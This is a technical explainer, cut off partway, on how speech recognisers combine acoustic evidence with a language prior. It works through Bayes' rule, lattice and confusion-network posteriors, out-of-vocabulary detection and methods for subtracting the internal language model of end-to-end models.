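# Telling heard words from guessed words in speech recognition, and marking the guesses

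## How a speech recogniser combines sound with expectation

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written text. It is used for video captions, dictation, meeting transcripts and voice assistants. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, regard transcribing any speaker in any surroundings as far from solved. Recognition is easier when people read aloud or dictate to a machine, because they speak more slowly and clearly than they usually do in conversation. A distant microphone, street noise or an accent missing from the system's training data makes recognition harder.

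The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). An evaluator lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript, counts the substituted, inserted and deleted words, and divides the total by the number of words in the reference. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a telephone call in which the speaker said "the phone is I left the portable phone upstairs" and the recogniser produced "the fullest I love to portable form of stores". Over the whole utterance of 13 words, the recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the WER is 10/13, or 76.9%. Insertions can raise the WER above 100%. For roughly the best systems of 2023–24, they give WERs of 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, 11% on meetings and 25.5% on dinner parties with distant microphones.

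Every wrong word in that telephone example is an ordinary English word, and a reader cannot tell from the line which words to doubt. This is because recognisers use both the sound and what they have stored about which words people use and in what order, and either can lead them to choose a word.

### Bayes' rule for speech

Speech recognisers began to use expectation in the 1950s. A 1952 Bell Labs machine recognised the ten digits from a single speaker by comparing the sound with ten stored patterns. It reached 97% to 99% accuracy with no knowledge of language. In 1959 Fry and Denes, at University College London, built a recogniser for four vowels and nine consonants. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it was the first to constrain its choices with the probability that one speech sound follows another. In the 1970s James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University and Frederick Jelinek's group at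 IBM independently developed a full statistical treatment. *A maximum likelihood approach to continuous speech recognition* (Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer, 1983) then treated recognition as a decoding problem, in which the sound is the coded message and the decoder must recover the words.

The formula underneath is Bayes' rule, the general rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(words | audio) = P(audio | words) × P(words) / P(audio)

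The upright bar reads "given". On the left stands the posterior, the probability of the words once the sound has come in. P(audio | words) is the probability that somebody who spoke those words would have produced this particular sound. P(words) is the probability of the words before any sound arrives, from the surrounding text and the training data alone. P(audio) is the same for every candidate transcript and so cannot change their ranking, which is why Aalto University's *Speech Recognition*, part of an online textbook, drops it from the search. That leaves a proportion:

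P(words | audio) ∝ P(audio | words) × P(words)

The component that estimates P(audio | words) is usually called the acoustic model, and the one that estimates P(words) is called the language model (Huber and Waibel, 2025, *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition*). "Acoustic evidence" is how strongly the sound favours one word over its rivals, and "language prior" is how probable the word was beforehand.

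### "Fifteen" or "fifty"

In a recording, for example, somebody says how many minutes a journey lasts, and the only candidates are "fifteen" and "fifty". The two words start alike and differ in stress and in the final consonant, which a bad telephone line can easily blur. With two candidates, Bayes' rule comes down to multiplying two ratios, one for how strongly the sound favours one word over the other and one for how strongly the prior does. The numbers below are invented.

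Suppose the line is good and a speaker saying "fifteen" would produce this sound nine times as often as a speaker saying "fifty". The sound then favours "fifteen" 9 to 1. The rest of the conversation favours neither word, so its odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 1, so the posterior probability of "fifteen" is 0.9.

Now suppose the noise of a passing lorry covers the word. The remaining sound fits both candidates equally well, a ratio of 1 to 1, but the conversation so far has made "fifteen" nine times as likely as "fifty". The product is again 9 to 1, so the posterior for "fifteen" is again 0.9.

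In another recording, the sound favours "fifty" 4 to 1, while the prior still favours "fifteen" 9 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 9 to 4 in favour of "fifteen", a posterior of 9/13, or about 0.69. The recogniser therefore writes "fifteen", even though the sound favours "fifty".

A reader who sees "fifteen, 0.9" therefore cannot tell whether the recording supports the word or a lorry drowned it out. The confidence score is the product of two factors, and neither can be recovered from it. Better calibration would not help. A score is well calibrated when it matches the share of words that turn out correct, and 0.9 can be perfectly calibrated both on a clear line and under lorry noise if nine words in ten are right in each case.

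The errors fall in different places, though. When the lorry's noise covers the word, the recogniser always writes "fifteen", which is wrong for every speaker who said "fifty" and right for the rest. On the good line with an even prior, the errors fall on both words alike, provided the sound is equally informative about each. So the guess fails for people who said the less expected thing, and they are often the people whose exact words a reader needs. The reported confidence is also accurate only if the prior matches how often each word is said. At a bus company whose journeys last fifty minutes as often as fifteen, the same recogniser under the same noise would still report 0.9 for a word that is right half the time.

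The prior is still useful, because people usually say likely things. If both ratios in the third recording are accurate, "fifteen" is the better bet, and a recogniser that relied on the sound alone would be wrong in nine such recordings out of thirteen. "Write" and "right" sound the same, so the acoustic evidence between them is 1 to 1 however good the microphone, and a recogniser can only choose between them by using the neighbouring words. Without a prior, it would have to guess at random between all such pairs, and whenever a cough or a slammed door half covered a word.

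### What the audio added

Bayes' rule also shows how to take the single number apart again. Write w for a word and x for the audio, and divide both sides of the rule by P(w):

P(w | x) / P(w) = P(x | w) / P(x)

Taking logarithms turns the divisions into subtractions. The logarithm of a probability, called a log probability, is 0 for a certain event and more negative for less probable events.

log P(w | x) − log P(w) = log P(x | w) − log P(x)

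The left side is the word's log probability after the sound minus its log probability before, which is what the audio added. The right side compares how well the audio fits this word with its average fit across all the candidates, weighted by their priors. The results below, in natural logarithms, are for the three recordings and one more in which the sound and the prior each favour "fifteen" 9 to 1.

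| Recording | Prior of "fifteen" | Posterior of "fifteen" | Audio added to "fifteen" | Audio added to "fifty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good line, even prior | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| Word under the lorry | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound against the prior | 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.26 | +1.12 |
| Good line, prior agrees | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.09 | −2.10 |

The two recordings with a posterior of 0.9 now have different values, +0.59 and 0. In the recording where the prior outweighed the sound, the winning word has a negative value.

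The sound in the bottom row is exactly as clear as in the top row, yet it added only 0.09 to "fifteen", because a word that starts at 0.9 has little room to rise. No recording could add more than about 0.105. A small gain therefore does not prove that the sound was poor; the word may just have been predictable. Subtracting the gain of "fifty" from the gain of "fifteen" gives about 2.20 in both rows, which is the logarithm of 9, the ratio in which the sound favoured "fifteen". This difference is the acoustic evidence, and it does not depend on the prior. Any method that uses only the winning word's own gain will tend to mark clearly spoken but predictable words as doubtful.

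Information theorists call this difference pointwise mutual information. Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, apply it to models that answer questions about video and sound because, as in the lorry example, a candidate can have a high probability given the audio because the question and the preceding words already favoured it. They estimate the "before" term by running the same model without the sound and pictures, which they describe as a practical approximation. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, do much the same for speech recognisers. They compare the probability of a stretch of transcript given the real clip with its probability given a silenced copy, divide by the number of characters, and call the result "audio lift". Both methods are approximate,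 since a network's output for silence may differ from the prior it uses when there is speech to transcribe.

### Why current models show neither factor

Until some years ago, recognisers computed the two factors separately. Most current systems are end-to-end models, in which one neural network maps audio to text, so anyone who wants the separate factors has to estimate them from outside. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) note in *End-to-End Speech Recognition* that this joint approach may mean giving up the classical separation into acoustic model and language model. In return, developers can train the whole network together on one kind of data, and the search for the best transcript is simpler.

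Many of these networks have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that represent the sound. OpenAI's Whisper, a recogniser that anyone can download, works on windows of 30 seconds. It cuts each window into 3,000 overlapping frames, one every 10 milliseconds, and its first layers shorten these to 1,500 vectors before the rest of the encoder processes them. The decoder then writes the text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; English words run to about 1.3 tokens on average. At every step the decoder assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the encoded audio and the tokens it has already written. The probability of the whole transcript is the product of the steps:

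P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Suppose a model's vocabulary splits "fifteen" into "fif" + "teen" and "fifty" into "fif" + "ty". Both words share the first piece, which might get a probability of 0.99, so the choice between them depends on the second. If "teen" gets 0.9, the probability of "fifteen" is the product of the two, about 0.89. Log probabilities are added instead of multiplied, giving −0.010 + (−0.105) = −0.115.

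Each factor in the product is already a posterior, conditioned on both the audio x and the earlier words. The network never computes P(audio | words) or P(words) as a number that a developer could print, and training does not require it to. For each token in a training transcript, the penalty is the negative log of the probability that the network gave the correct token. Raising that probability reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the network used the sound or the preceding words to do it.

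The model still contains a prior. Jurafsky and Martin call the decoder essentially a conditional language model, one that learns the wording patterns of its training transcripts along with their sounds. They quote Whisper's developers, who report that early versions wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for speakers. Many training transcripts included the speaker's name, so the network learned to supply one, even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal it.

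Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) models are end-to-end models that rely less on expectation. They pick a symbol for every slice of encoded sound and treat each choice as independent of the others, given the audio. Jurafsky and Martin say that a CTC model does not implicitly learn a language model as a decoder does, and they consider it essential to add a separate one. They expect an added language model to help encoder–decoder models "at least slightly". This difference gives some idea of how much the decoder has already learned about which words to expect.

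A speech LLM has more built-in expectation about wording because it contains a large language model (LLM), a network that has learned to continue text from an enormous quantity of writing. In the usual design, which *Self-Improvement for Audio Large Language Model using Unlabeled Speech* (2025) describes, a pretrained speech encoder feeds the language model, which predicts each token from the audio sequence and the text so far. An adapter between the two converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside its text instructions. In the models that *Speech Block Influence* (2026) examines, audio positions outnumbered text positions by 6 to 22 times, but this ratio doesn't show which source decides a given word. Speech LLMs made up seven of the eleven widely used open models that Lebryk and colleagues tested, and the other four used an older kind of decoder.

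### Mishearings, fabrications and correct guesses

A mishearing is a wrong word that sounds like the word spoken. Huber and Waibel collected recordings on which their recogniser, a modified Whisper, repeatedly missed rare words. It transcribed "Lottia", a genus of sea snails, as "Lodea" in one clip and "Latia" in another. It once transcribed "PIPOW", the name of a software framework, as "PayPal". A reader who knows the subject can often work out the right word from the sound of the wrong one.

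Unlike a misheard word, a fabricated word, which much of the literature calls a hallucination, doesn't help the reader work out what was said. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, told their annotators to mark any part of a transcript with "no phonetic correspondence with the content of the audio signal", and used examples to explain how this differs from a phonetic error. Whisper, among others, has produced such text even from recordings that contain no speech. WER is a poor way to detect fabrications. Barański and colleagues found them in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, the equivalent of one wrong word in sixteen. WER also gives every word equal weight, so a made-up figure counts no more than a misplaced "the".

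These definitions classify an error by how closely the transcribed word resembles the spoken one, which does not always reveal the error's source. If the word drowned out by the lorry was "fifty", someone who compared the transcript with a clean copy of the recording would class "fifteen" as a mishearing, since the words sound alike. But the prior alone produced "fifteen", and the similarity is a coincidence.

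A word supplied by the prior can also be correct, and accuracy measures such as word error rate (WER) then count it as a success, just like a word that the sound fully supported. Lebryk and colleagues silenced spoken numbers in public test recordings, and on one collection of audiobooks the best models still wrote the exact missing number about 40% of the time. Numbers are hard to guess from the neighbouring words, and Lebryk and colleagues attribute part of the effect to cues in the voice and the recording that mark a clip as belonging to a familiar benchmark. Weak reliance on the sound is not limited to recordings with silenced numbers. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (Sailor, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% to 49% of correctly transcribed single words, depending on the system, relied only weakly on their own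 stretch of audio.

A recogniser can produce a fabrication and a correct guess in the same way, when it has a strong prior for a word and the sound doesn't show which word was spoken. The difference is in what the speaker said, and if noise covered the word, the recording no longer contains that information. A score that measures acoustic support will therefore flag both. A score trained to predict correctness will tend to pass the correct guess, but it will also pass fabrications that resemble guesses that are usually right.

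## Recognisers that scored sound and word sequence separately

Speech recognisers of the 1990s and 2000s used a separate model for each of the two factors in Bayes' rule, and a developer could read both scores for every word. The acoustic model was usually a hidden Markov model (HMM). It represents each phone, a single speech sound, as a short chain of states, each with its own probability distribution over the audio in that part of the sound. To score a word, the recogniser lines up the audio frames with the word's states and multiplies the frames' probabilities. The language model was an n-gram model, which estimates a word's probability given the few words before it by counting word sequences in a large body of text. A trigram model uses the previous two words.

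Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, used a typical system from around 2000. Its acoustic model was trained on about 60 hours of Switchboard telephone conversations, and its trigram model on about 2.2 million words of transcripts.

For each word it considered, such a recogniser kept an acoustic score, log P(audio | word), and a language score, log P(word | previous words). Suppose it has to choose between "fifteen" and "fifty" again, with these invented scores in natural logarithms:

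| Word | Acoustic score | Language score | Total with language weight 1 | Total with language weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fifteen" | −10 | −1 | −11 | −10 |
| "fifty" | −9 | −3 | −12 | −9 |

With both scores counted in full, "fifteen" leads by 1, and its posterior is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. With a language weight of 0, only the sound counts, so "fifty" leads by 1 and the posterior of "fifteen" drops to 0.27. The recogniser therefore writes "fifteen" only because of the language scores. Those scores alone would have given it 0.88, so the audio lowered its probability.

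### Why the language score needed a weight

In practice, acoustic scores were never on the same scale as language scores. An HMM treats successive frames as independent once the state is fixed. But frames 10 milliseconds apart in the middle of a vowel are nearly identical, so the model counts much the same evidence several times. This makes the differences between words' acoustic scores far too large, and they outweigh the language scores. Developers compensated by multiplying the language log probabilities by a constant, the language-model weight. It was 12 in the Switchboard system and 13 in a second system that Mangu and colleagues used for radio and television news.

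To see the effect, suppose the acoustic model counts everything twelve times, so that the acoustic scores above become −120 and −108.

| Treatment of the scores | Total for "fifteen" | Total for "fifty" | Posterior of "fifteen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −121 | −111 | 0.00005 |
| Language scores multiplied by 12 | −132 | −144 | 0.999994 |
| Acoustic scores divided by 12 | −11 | −12 | 0.73 |

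The second and third treatments pick the same word, because the choice depends only on the ratio between the two scales. But they give very different probabilities, and a confidence score depends on getting the probability right. Mangu and colleagues tried different scales on separate recordings and got the best results when they left the language scores alone and divided the acoustic scores by the weight. They took this as support for the usual explanation, that the frames are less independent than the model assumes.

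Recognisers had to use the same constant for every sound in every recording. In the example, dividing by 6 instead of 12 would give the two words equal scores. A developer could therefore see which word matched the sound better, but how much better depended on a tuned number.

### Word posteriors from lists and lattices

A recogniser's best-scoring transcript is the most probable sentence as a whole, which is not always the one with the fewest wrong words. Mangu and colleagues show this with an N-best list, which ranks the N most probable transcripts. In their example, the speaker said "I'm doing fine", but the top transcript of ten was "I do inside". It had a posterior probability of 0.16, and every word was wrong.

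A word's posterior from such a list is the sum of the posteriors of all the transcripts that have the word in the same position. "Doing" occurs in seven of the ten transcripts and gets 0.49, against 0.29 for "do". In the first position, "by" gets 0.45 and "I" gets 0.34. In the third, "fine" has the highest posterior, at 0.28. Taking the best word in each position gives "by doing fine", which has one error instead of three, although that sentence had a posterior of only 0.11. "I'm" appeared in none of the ten transcripts, so its posterior is zero.

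Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, had already used lists this way to choose the transcript with the fewest expected word errors. On the Switchboard recordings, the method lowered the WER from 38.5% to 37.9% with up to 300 transcripts per utterance. Lists of 1,000 brought no significant further gain.

A word lattice holds many more alternatives. It is a network in which each link is a candidate word with a start time, an end time and its two scores. Every route from the first node to the last is a possible transcript. The Switchboard lattices had an average of 1,350 links for each word spoken. If the recogniser had always chosen the route with the fewest errors, its WER would have been 9.5% instead of 38.5%. The lattices therefore contained most of the correct words, but the scores ranked some wrong words above them.

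The 2,427 lattices in that test contained about 10⁸¹ routes, too many to add up one at a time. The forward–backward algorithm computes the same sums by working through the nodes in order. A forward pass totals the scores of all partial routes from the start to each node, and a backward pass does the same from each node to the end. The posterior of a link is the forward total at its start, times its own score, times the backward total at its end, divided by the total for the whole lattice.

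A lattice with four routes can be checked by hand. The scores below are invented. They are ordinary numbers, not logarithms, and already combine sound and language. "Fifteen" scores 0.5 and "fifty" scores 0.2. After "fifteen", "minutes" scores 0.4 and "minute" scores 0.1. After "fifty", "minutes" scores 0.3 and "minute" scores 0.45.

| Route | Score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| fifteen minutes | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
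| fifteen minute | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.125 |
| fifty minutes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.15 |
| fifty minute | 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 | 0.225 |

The backward total after "fifteen" is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so all routes through the word sum to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Those through "fifty" sum to 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The whole lattice sums to 0.40, which gives posteriors of 0.625 and 0.375. Based only on its own score, "fifteen" would have had 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The next word lowered this, so a lattice posterior reflects expectations from the words that follow as well as from those before.

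"Minutes" appears on two links here, one after each number, so neither link's posterior is the posterior of the word. In a real lattice, the same word may occur many times with slightly different start and end times. Frank Wessel and his colleagues therefore added the posteriors of all links that had the same word and covered the same moment of audio. Their 2001 version, which takes the highest such sum within the word's time span, became a standard confidence score. Wessel, Macherey and Ney had already found in *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures* (1999) that lattice posteriors were better than N-best list posteriors.

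### Confusion networks

Mangu and colleagues grouped the links in a different way that also shows which words compete. Their algorithm turns a lattice into a confusion network, a row of positions with a short list of competing words at each.

1. Remove every link with a very low posterior, below 0.001 in the Switchboard tests. Otherwise a single improbable route on which "be" comes before "me" would stop the algorithm from treating the two as rivals.
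2. Group the links that have the same word, start time and end time.
3. Merge groups of the same word that overlap in time, beginning with the most similar pair. The posteriors weight the overlap, so that unlikely copies have little influence.
4. Merge groups of different words, using their posteriors and the similarity of their phones, until all the groups stand in one order.
5. If the posteriors at a position add up to less than 1, give the remainder to an empty word, which stands for the possibility that nobody spoke a word there.

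The four-route lattice becomes two positions. The first holds "fifteen" (0.625) or "fifty" (0.375), and the second holds "minutes" (0.65) or "minute" (0.35). Choosing the word with the highest posterior at each position gives what Mangu and colleagues call the consensus hypothesis. It lowered the WER from 38.5% to 37.3% on one set of Switchboard recordings, from 42.9% to 41.6% on another, and from 33.1% to 32.5% on broadcast news. Xu, Povey and colleagues (2010) later pursued the same aim with a different, iterative method in *An Improved Consensus-Like Method for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding and Lattice Combination*.

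The recogniser got more than a third of its words wrong overall, but its lists of rivals helped show which words were likely to be right. At a quarter of the positions in the first Switchboard set, only one candidate remained, and it was correct 97% of the time. Another quarter had two candidates, and the higher-scoring one was correct 90% of the time. When the two best candidates at a position had close scores, choosing the higher one was barely better than choosing at random.

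Still, the posteriors in a confusion network combine evidence from the sound and the word sequence. A position may have a single candidate because the sound was clear or because the language model lowered the posterior of every alternative below the threshold. The posteriors also tended to be too high, since the lattice contains only some of the possible words and the missing ones get no probability. Developers often corrected this by training a second model that took the posterior as one of several inputs.

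### Varying the weight

Since the recogniser kept the two scores apart, a developer could change the language model's weight, search again and compare the results. The acoustic stability score uses this method. The recogniser transcribes the same recording several times with different language-model weights, and a program aligns the results with the normal transcript. Each word's score is the share of these transcripts in which it appears at the same point.

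In the opening example, "fifteen" and "fifty" score equally at a weight of 0.5, and "fifteen" scores higher at any weight above that. It is therefore chosen at four of the five weights 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, which gives it a stability of 0.8. If "fifteen" had also matched the sound better, it would have been chosen at all five.

When a passing lorry covers the number, both candidates have the same acoustic score and only the prior separates them. "Fifteen" therefore wins at every weight above zero, and its stability is 1. The test finds words that the prior imposed against the sound, but it can miss words that the prior supplied when there was no usable sound. With thousands of words in the vocabulary, the failure would probably be less complete, since some rival is likely to fit the noise slightly better and win at a low weight. Recomputing the posterior with a weight of exactly 0 does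 expose the covered word, whose posterior falls from 0.88 to 0.5 with the language scores used above.

Wessel and colleagues compared acoustic stability with the ordinary word posterior as confidence scores on English, German and Dutch recordings, and the posterior was clearly better. But a confidence score has to predict which words are wrong, and the prior helps with that. The result therefore doesn't show which measure is better at finding words that depend on the prior, whether or not they are correct.

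### Words outside the vocabulary

The recogniser had a fixed vocabulary, and any word outside it had a prior of zero, so its posterior was also zero however clearly someone said it. Kombrink, Burget and colleagues (2009) point out in *Posterior-based Out of Vocabulary Word Detection in Telephone Speech* that the recogniser must then fit similar-sounding words from its vocabulary to the audio. It often gets the neighbouring words wrong too, because the n-gram model scores them using the wrong word as context.

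*Confidence Estimation, OOV Detection and Language ID Using Phone-to-Word Transduction* (White, Zweig and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from newspaper text read aloud. ("OOV" stands for "out of vocabulary".) The speaker said "numerous" and "art", but the transcript contained "new", "morris", "are" and "part" instead. No microphone could have prevented these mishearings, because neither spoken word was in the vocabulary.

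Hynek Heřmanský and researchers in Switzerland, Brno and Baltimore looked for such words by running two recognisers side by side. The strongly constrained one has the full vocabulary and language model. The weakly constrained one only identifies phones and has no word list. If their outputs conflict for a stretch of audio, the first may have output a word that the sound doesn't support. In *Recovery from Model Inconsistency in Multilingual Speech Recognition*, a joint workshop report, Heřmanský, Burget and colleagues aimed to estimate phone-like classes from the acoustic evidence alone.

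Ketabdar and Hermansky (2006), in *Identifying unexpected words using in-context and out-of-context phoneme posteriors*, tried the idea on strings of spoken digits. A neural network estimated the probabilities of 29 phones for each frame from a limited stretch of sound. An HMM then combined these estimates with the vocabulary and grammar and produced a second set of probabilities for the same frame. The experimenters measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows when one of them gives substantial probability to something that the other nearly rules out:

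D = Σ S(phone) × log₂[S(phone) / C(phone)]

S is the distribution from the sound alone, and C is the distribution that also uses context. Suppose there are only two phones, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in S and 0.01 and 0.99 in C. The divergence is 0.8 × log₂(80) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.99), or about 4.6 bits. Under lorry noise, S might be 0.5 and 0.5, and with the same C the divergence is still about 2.3 bits. On this arithmetic, the divergence should also rise when the sound doesn't determine the word, a case that acoustic stability can miss.

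Ketabdar and Hermansky removed one digit word at a time from the vocabulary and ran the system on 2,169 test utterances. They averaged the divergence over ten frames and raised an alarm when it passed a threshold. When "three" was removed, the divergence for "five three zero" peaked over the missing word. At a given false-alarm rate, the method found more of the removed words than two conventional scores that averaged phone probabilities within each recognised word. However, the task was tiny, and Ketabdar and Hermansky note that the divergence can also be large when the context was right and the reading of the sound was wrong, so a correct guess would also raise the alarm.

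### Results on larger vocabularies

Burget, Schwarz and colleagues (2008), in *Combination of strongly and weakly constrained recognizers for reliable detection of OOVs*, extended the comparison to *Wall Street Journal* articles read aloud. They trained a small neural network on the phone probabilities from both recognisers to detect errors, instead of using a fixed formula for the gap. The network's score was the best single confidence measure in their tests. The recordings suited the method, though, because most of the errors came from words missing from the recogniser's vocabulary rather than from misrecognised words that were in it.

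Kombrink and colleagues therefore moved on to CallHome, a collection of telephone conversations on which the recogniser made many errors of both kinds. They cut its vocabulary from about 38,000 words to 2,860, which left out 5.84% of the words in the test recordings. The network took as input 45 phone probabilities from each recogniser for the current frame and for one frame on either side, and sorted the audio into silence, correct words, misrecognised known words and missing words. "Belgium" was missing from the vocabulary and was transcribed as a sequence of other words ending in "them", and the network's estimate rose over that stretch.

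The results below are equal error rates for finding missing words. The alarm threshold is set so that the share of missing words the system overlooks equals the share of other words it wrongly flags. The equal error rate is that share, so lower is better.

| Test recordings | Best score from the lattice alone | Network trained on the same collection | Network trained on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
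| *Wall Street Journal*, read | 18.62% | 11.41% | 14.35% |
| CallHome, conversation | 35.08% | 21.73% | 25.80% |

The second recogniser clearly added information that the lattice lacked, and much of the benefit carried over from one kind of speech to the other. The results were weaker as marks in a transcript. When Kombrink and colleagues had the network assign every recognised word in the conversations to its most probable class, it caught only 21% of the missing-word cases, and 61% of the words it put in that class belonged there. The missing words were also ordinary English words that the experimenters had removed from the word list. They left out about a tenth of the sentences because they contained words outside even the 38,000-word dictionary, and those are the words a real user would most need flagged.

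White and colleagues compared written strings instead of frame-by-frame probabilities. They took the phone recogniser's single best sequence of phones and converted it back into words with a pronunciation dictionary, a language model and a table of likely phone errors. If the phones were right, this second route tended to produce the same words as the main recogniser. If the main recogniser had forced a word, the second route also had to guess and was unlikely to produce the same one. Where the main transcript had "new morris" for "numerous", the second route gave "new works".

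Their statistical classifier used the agreement between the two word strings, counts of mismatched phones and the ordinary lattice posterior. On about 19,000 words of newspaper text, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words and a WER of about 12%, they set the threshold so that 2% of correct words were wrongly flagged. The lattice posterior alone then found 25% of all errors and 15% of the missing words. Adding the comparisons raised these figures to 40% and 30%. In a 1,000-word transcript with 120 wrong words, a reader would see about 48 marks on wrong words and 18 on correct ones, and about 72 errors would go unmarked.

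White and colleagues liken their method to varying the language-model weight, which Lin Chase had studied in a 1997 thesis as a way of detecting errors. Their weak recogniser still relied partly on expectation, because it used the probability that one phone follows another, and the conversion back into words used a trigram model. In *OOV Detection by Joint Word/Phone Lattice Alignment* (2007), Lin, Bilmes and colleagues kept the alternative words and phones by aligning a whole lattice of each, then looked for stretches where the two lattices matched badly.

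### What merging the two models changed

The old recognisers did not give a clean measure of how well a word fitted the sound. An acoustic score of −10 cannot be interpreted by itself because it depends on the length of the word and on the recording. Only the difference between rivals over the same stretch of audio is informative, and the old recognisers inflated that difference. In the example with twelvefold counting, switching off the language model without rescaling the acoustic scores would have given "fifty" 0.999994, whereas properly scaled scores give it 0.73.

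The fixed vocabulary caused a separate problem. As White and colleagues observe, the recogniser outputs whichever words match best, however poor or irrelevant the input. "New morris" may well have matched the sound of "numerous" far better than any other sequence of listed words. That lead would look like strong acoustic evidence, even though all the candidates fitted the sound badly. A cough or a slammed door could produce the same misleading result. The phone recogniser helped because it could represent sequences of sounds that no listed word contained.

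End-to-end models removed the fixed word list, since a decoder that outputs word pieces can spell a name that was not in its training data. They also removed the scaling constant between two separately trained models. But developers lost the separate scores for sound and word sequence. With a lattice, they could set the language weight to zero and recompute every word's probability without processing the audio again. They also had start and end times for each candidate word, so they knew which stretch of audio to check against a second recogniser.

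An end-to-end model given the opening example would output "fifteen" at 0.73, with no way to set the weight to zero. To find out what the sound contributed, a developer first has to estimate the prior the network has learned, then subtract it.

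## Subtracting the hidden language model from end-to-end recognisers

Developers first tried to isolate an end-to-end recogniser's prior so that they could replace it. The recogniser learns this prior from its training transcripts and keeps it even when people use different words. *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion* (McDermott, Sak and Variani, 2020) describes a recogniser trained on about 190,000 hours of YouTube videos. The recogniser's WER was 11.3% on YouTube and 17.5% on spoken search queries.

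They also trained a separate language model on the YouTube transcripts, and its perplexity shows how much the wording of the queries differed. Perplexity is the number of equally likely choices that would leave the same uncertainty about the next token. It was 8.9 on YouTube speech and 36.5 on the queries. A language model trained on query transcripts scored 11.1 on the queries.

The most common way to adapt an end-to-end recogniser is shallow fusion, which adds the weighted log probability from a new language model to the recogniser's own score. That score is already a log posterior, so the sum includes both the new language model and the prior the recogniser learned in training.

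In the previous section's example, the recogniser gives "fifteen" a posterior of 0.73, and its prior alone would give 0.88. Suppose a bus company installs the recogniser and its passengers say "fifteen" and "fifty" equally often. A language model trained on their calls gives both words the same score, so shallow fusion leaves "fifteen" at 0.73. But the posterior should be only 0.27, because with an even prior it depends on the sound alone.

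### The density ratio

McDermott and colleagues divide out the old prior before they put in the new one. They assume that a given sentence sounds much the same in both settings, so that P(audio | words) does not change. Bayes' rule then gives:

P_new(words | audio) ∝ P_old(words | audio) × P_new(words) / P_old(words)

The fraction on the right is the density ratio. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the recogniser on recordings and transcripts from the old setting.
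2. Train a language model on those transcripts alone, as a stand-in for the prior that the recogniser has learned.
3. Train another language model on text from the new setting.
4. As the recogniser scores each possible next token, subtract the old language model's log probability and add the new one's, each multiplied by a weight.

Shallow fusion lowered the WER on the search queries from 17.5% to 14.5%, and the density ratio lowered it to 12.5%. When the recogniser had already been trained further on 21,000 hours of recorded queries, the density ratio only lowered the WER from 7.8% to 7.4%. It also slows recognition because both language models have to run at every step of the search, as *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out.

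According to Bayes' rule, both weights should be 1, but when McDermott and colleagues gave the two language models the same weight on a separate set of queries, the WER was 16.3% at a weight of 1, compared with 13.1% at 0.5 and 18.0% at 0. They call the need for weights a clear weakness and suggest that the language model inside the recogniser may be more limited than the separate one that stands in for it. If so, the stand-in was a poor approximation of the prior it was meant to cancel.

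### Reading the prior from the recogniser

Variani, Rybach and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Autoregressive Transducer (HAT)*, estimated the hidden language model from the recogniser itself. Their recogniser was a transducer, an end-to-end model in which an encoder turns the audio into vectors and a prediction network turns the tokens written so far into another vector. A joint network adds an audio vector to the token vector and computes a score for each possible next token. If a developer leaves the audio vector out of the sum, the scores depend only on the earlier tokens, as in a language model.

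A standard transducer complicates this subtraction because it has a blank symbol, which moves it on to the next slice of audio without writing anything. *On Minimum Word Error Rate Training of the Hybrid Autoregressive Transducer* (2020) explains that the blank competes with the tokens for probability, so the token probabilities are still biased after the audio has been removed. Variani and colleagues therefore designed a model that first computes the probability of writing anything at all and then, separately, the probability of each token.

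With the same external language model, a standard transducer had a WER of 8.0% on Google voice queries and the hybrid transducer had 6.6%. The tokens in this test were 42 speech sounds, so the subtracted prior was over sequences of sounds. A dictionary and the external language model supplied the words.

Developers would have to train a new recogniser to use the hybrid design. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, extended the idea to existing transducers and encoder–decoder models. An exact calculation of the prior would average the recogniser's output over every recording that could go with the earlier words, which is impossible in practice. Internal language model estimation (ILME) replaces that average with one extra calculation per step:

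1. Compute each token's probability in the usual way, from the audio and the earlier tokens.
2. Set the audio vector to zero and compute the probabilities again. In an encoder–decoder model, this vector is the summary of the encoded audio that the decoder receives at each step.
3. In a transducer, discard the blank and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Combine the results with the new language model, using two tuned weights, a and b:

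score = log P(token | audio, earlier tokens) + a × log P_new(token | earlier tokens) − b × log P_internal(token | earlier tokens)

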